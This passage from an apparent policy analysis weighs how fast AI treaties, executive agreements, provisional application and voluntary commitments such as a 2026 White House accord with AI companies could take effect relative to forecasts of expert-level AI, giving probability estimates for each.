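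Even the earliest date falls after the period covered by that forecast. By the group's figures, there is therefore at least a 35 to 65 per cent chance that expert-level AI arrives before any of these treaties could become binding.

The forecast may be too early. Until recently the forecasters expected automated AI research much later, and even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it before 2029. The research group Epoch AI found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that two models given an open-ended research problem achieved only 15 and 2 per cent of the gain from a recent human method. But the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). If the forecast is two or three years too early, a fast bilateral agreement could arrive in time, but a global treaty probably could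 not.

A late treaty could still help limit the spread of a technology. The NPT, for example, entered into force almost 25 years after the first nuclear explosion. But if advocates of a treaty to prevent superintelligence from being built are right about the danger, that treaty would be too late once superintelligence existed.

### Instruments that work faster

Executive agreements do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles took effect about four months after they were signed in 1972, once ordinary majorities in Congress had approved them. US law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that significantly limits the country's armaments. It is unclear whether a cap on training civilian AI models would count as such an agreement, so a president might claim the power to accept one without Congress.

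Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. A state can usually end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, so this method is faster than ratification but less stable.

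If an executive agreement raised the chance of taking effect from 70 to 95 per cent, but lowered the chance of lasting ten years from 63 to 50 per cent, the US–China estimate would rise only from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. The main benefit would be taking effect sooner, which may matter more than lasting ten years if AI develops as quickly as the forecasters expect.

Promises that need no treaty are even faster. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. Neither country could properly verify the other's cuts, and either could reverse its own.

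The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, while none of the eight arms control treaties entered into force within a year.

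The accord covers several of the world's leading developers but no Chinese ones, and its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one does not breach a treaty. There is perhaps a 65 per cent chance that all six companies will have named an auditor by the deadline, since doing so is simple and the White House is watching. Pausing a model because of an auditor's findings is a much bigger step, and the chance that an audit under the accord publicly delays or stops a major model by the end of 2027 is closer to 10 per cent.
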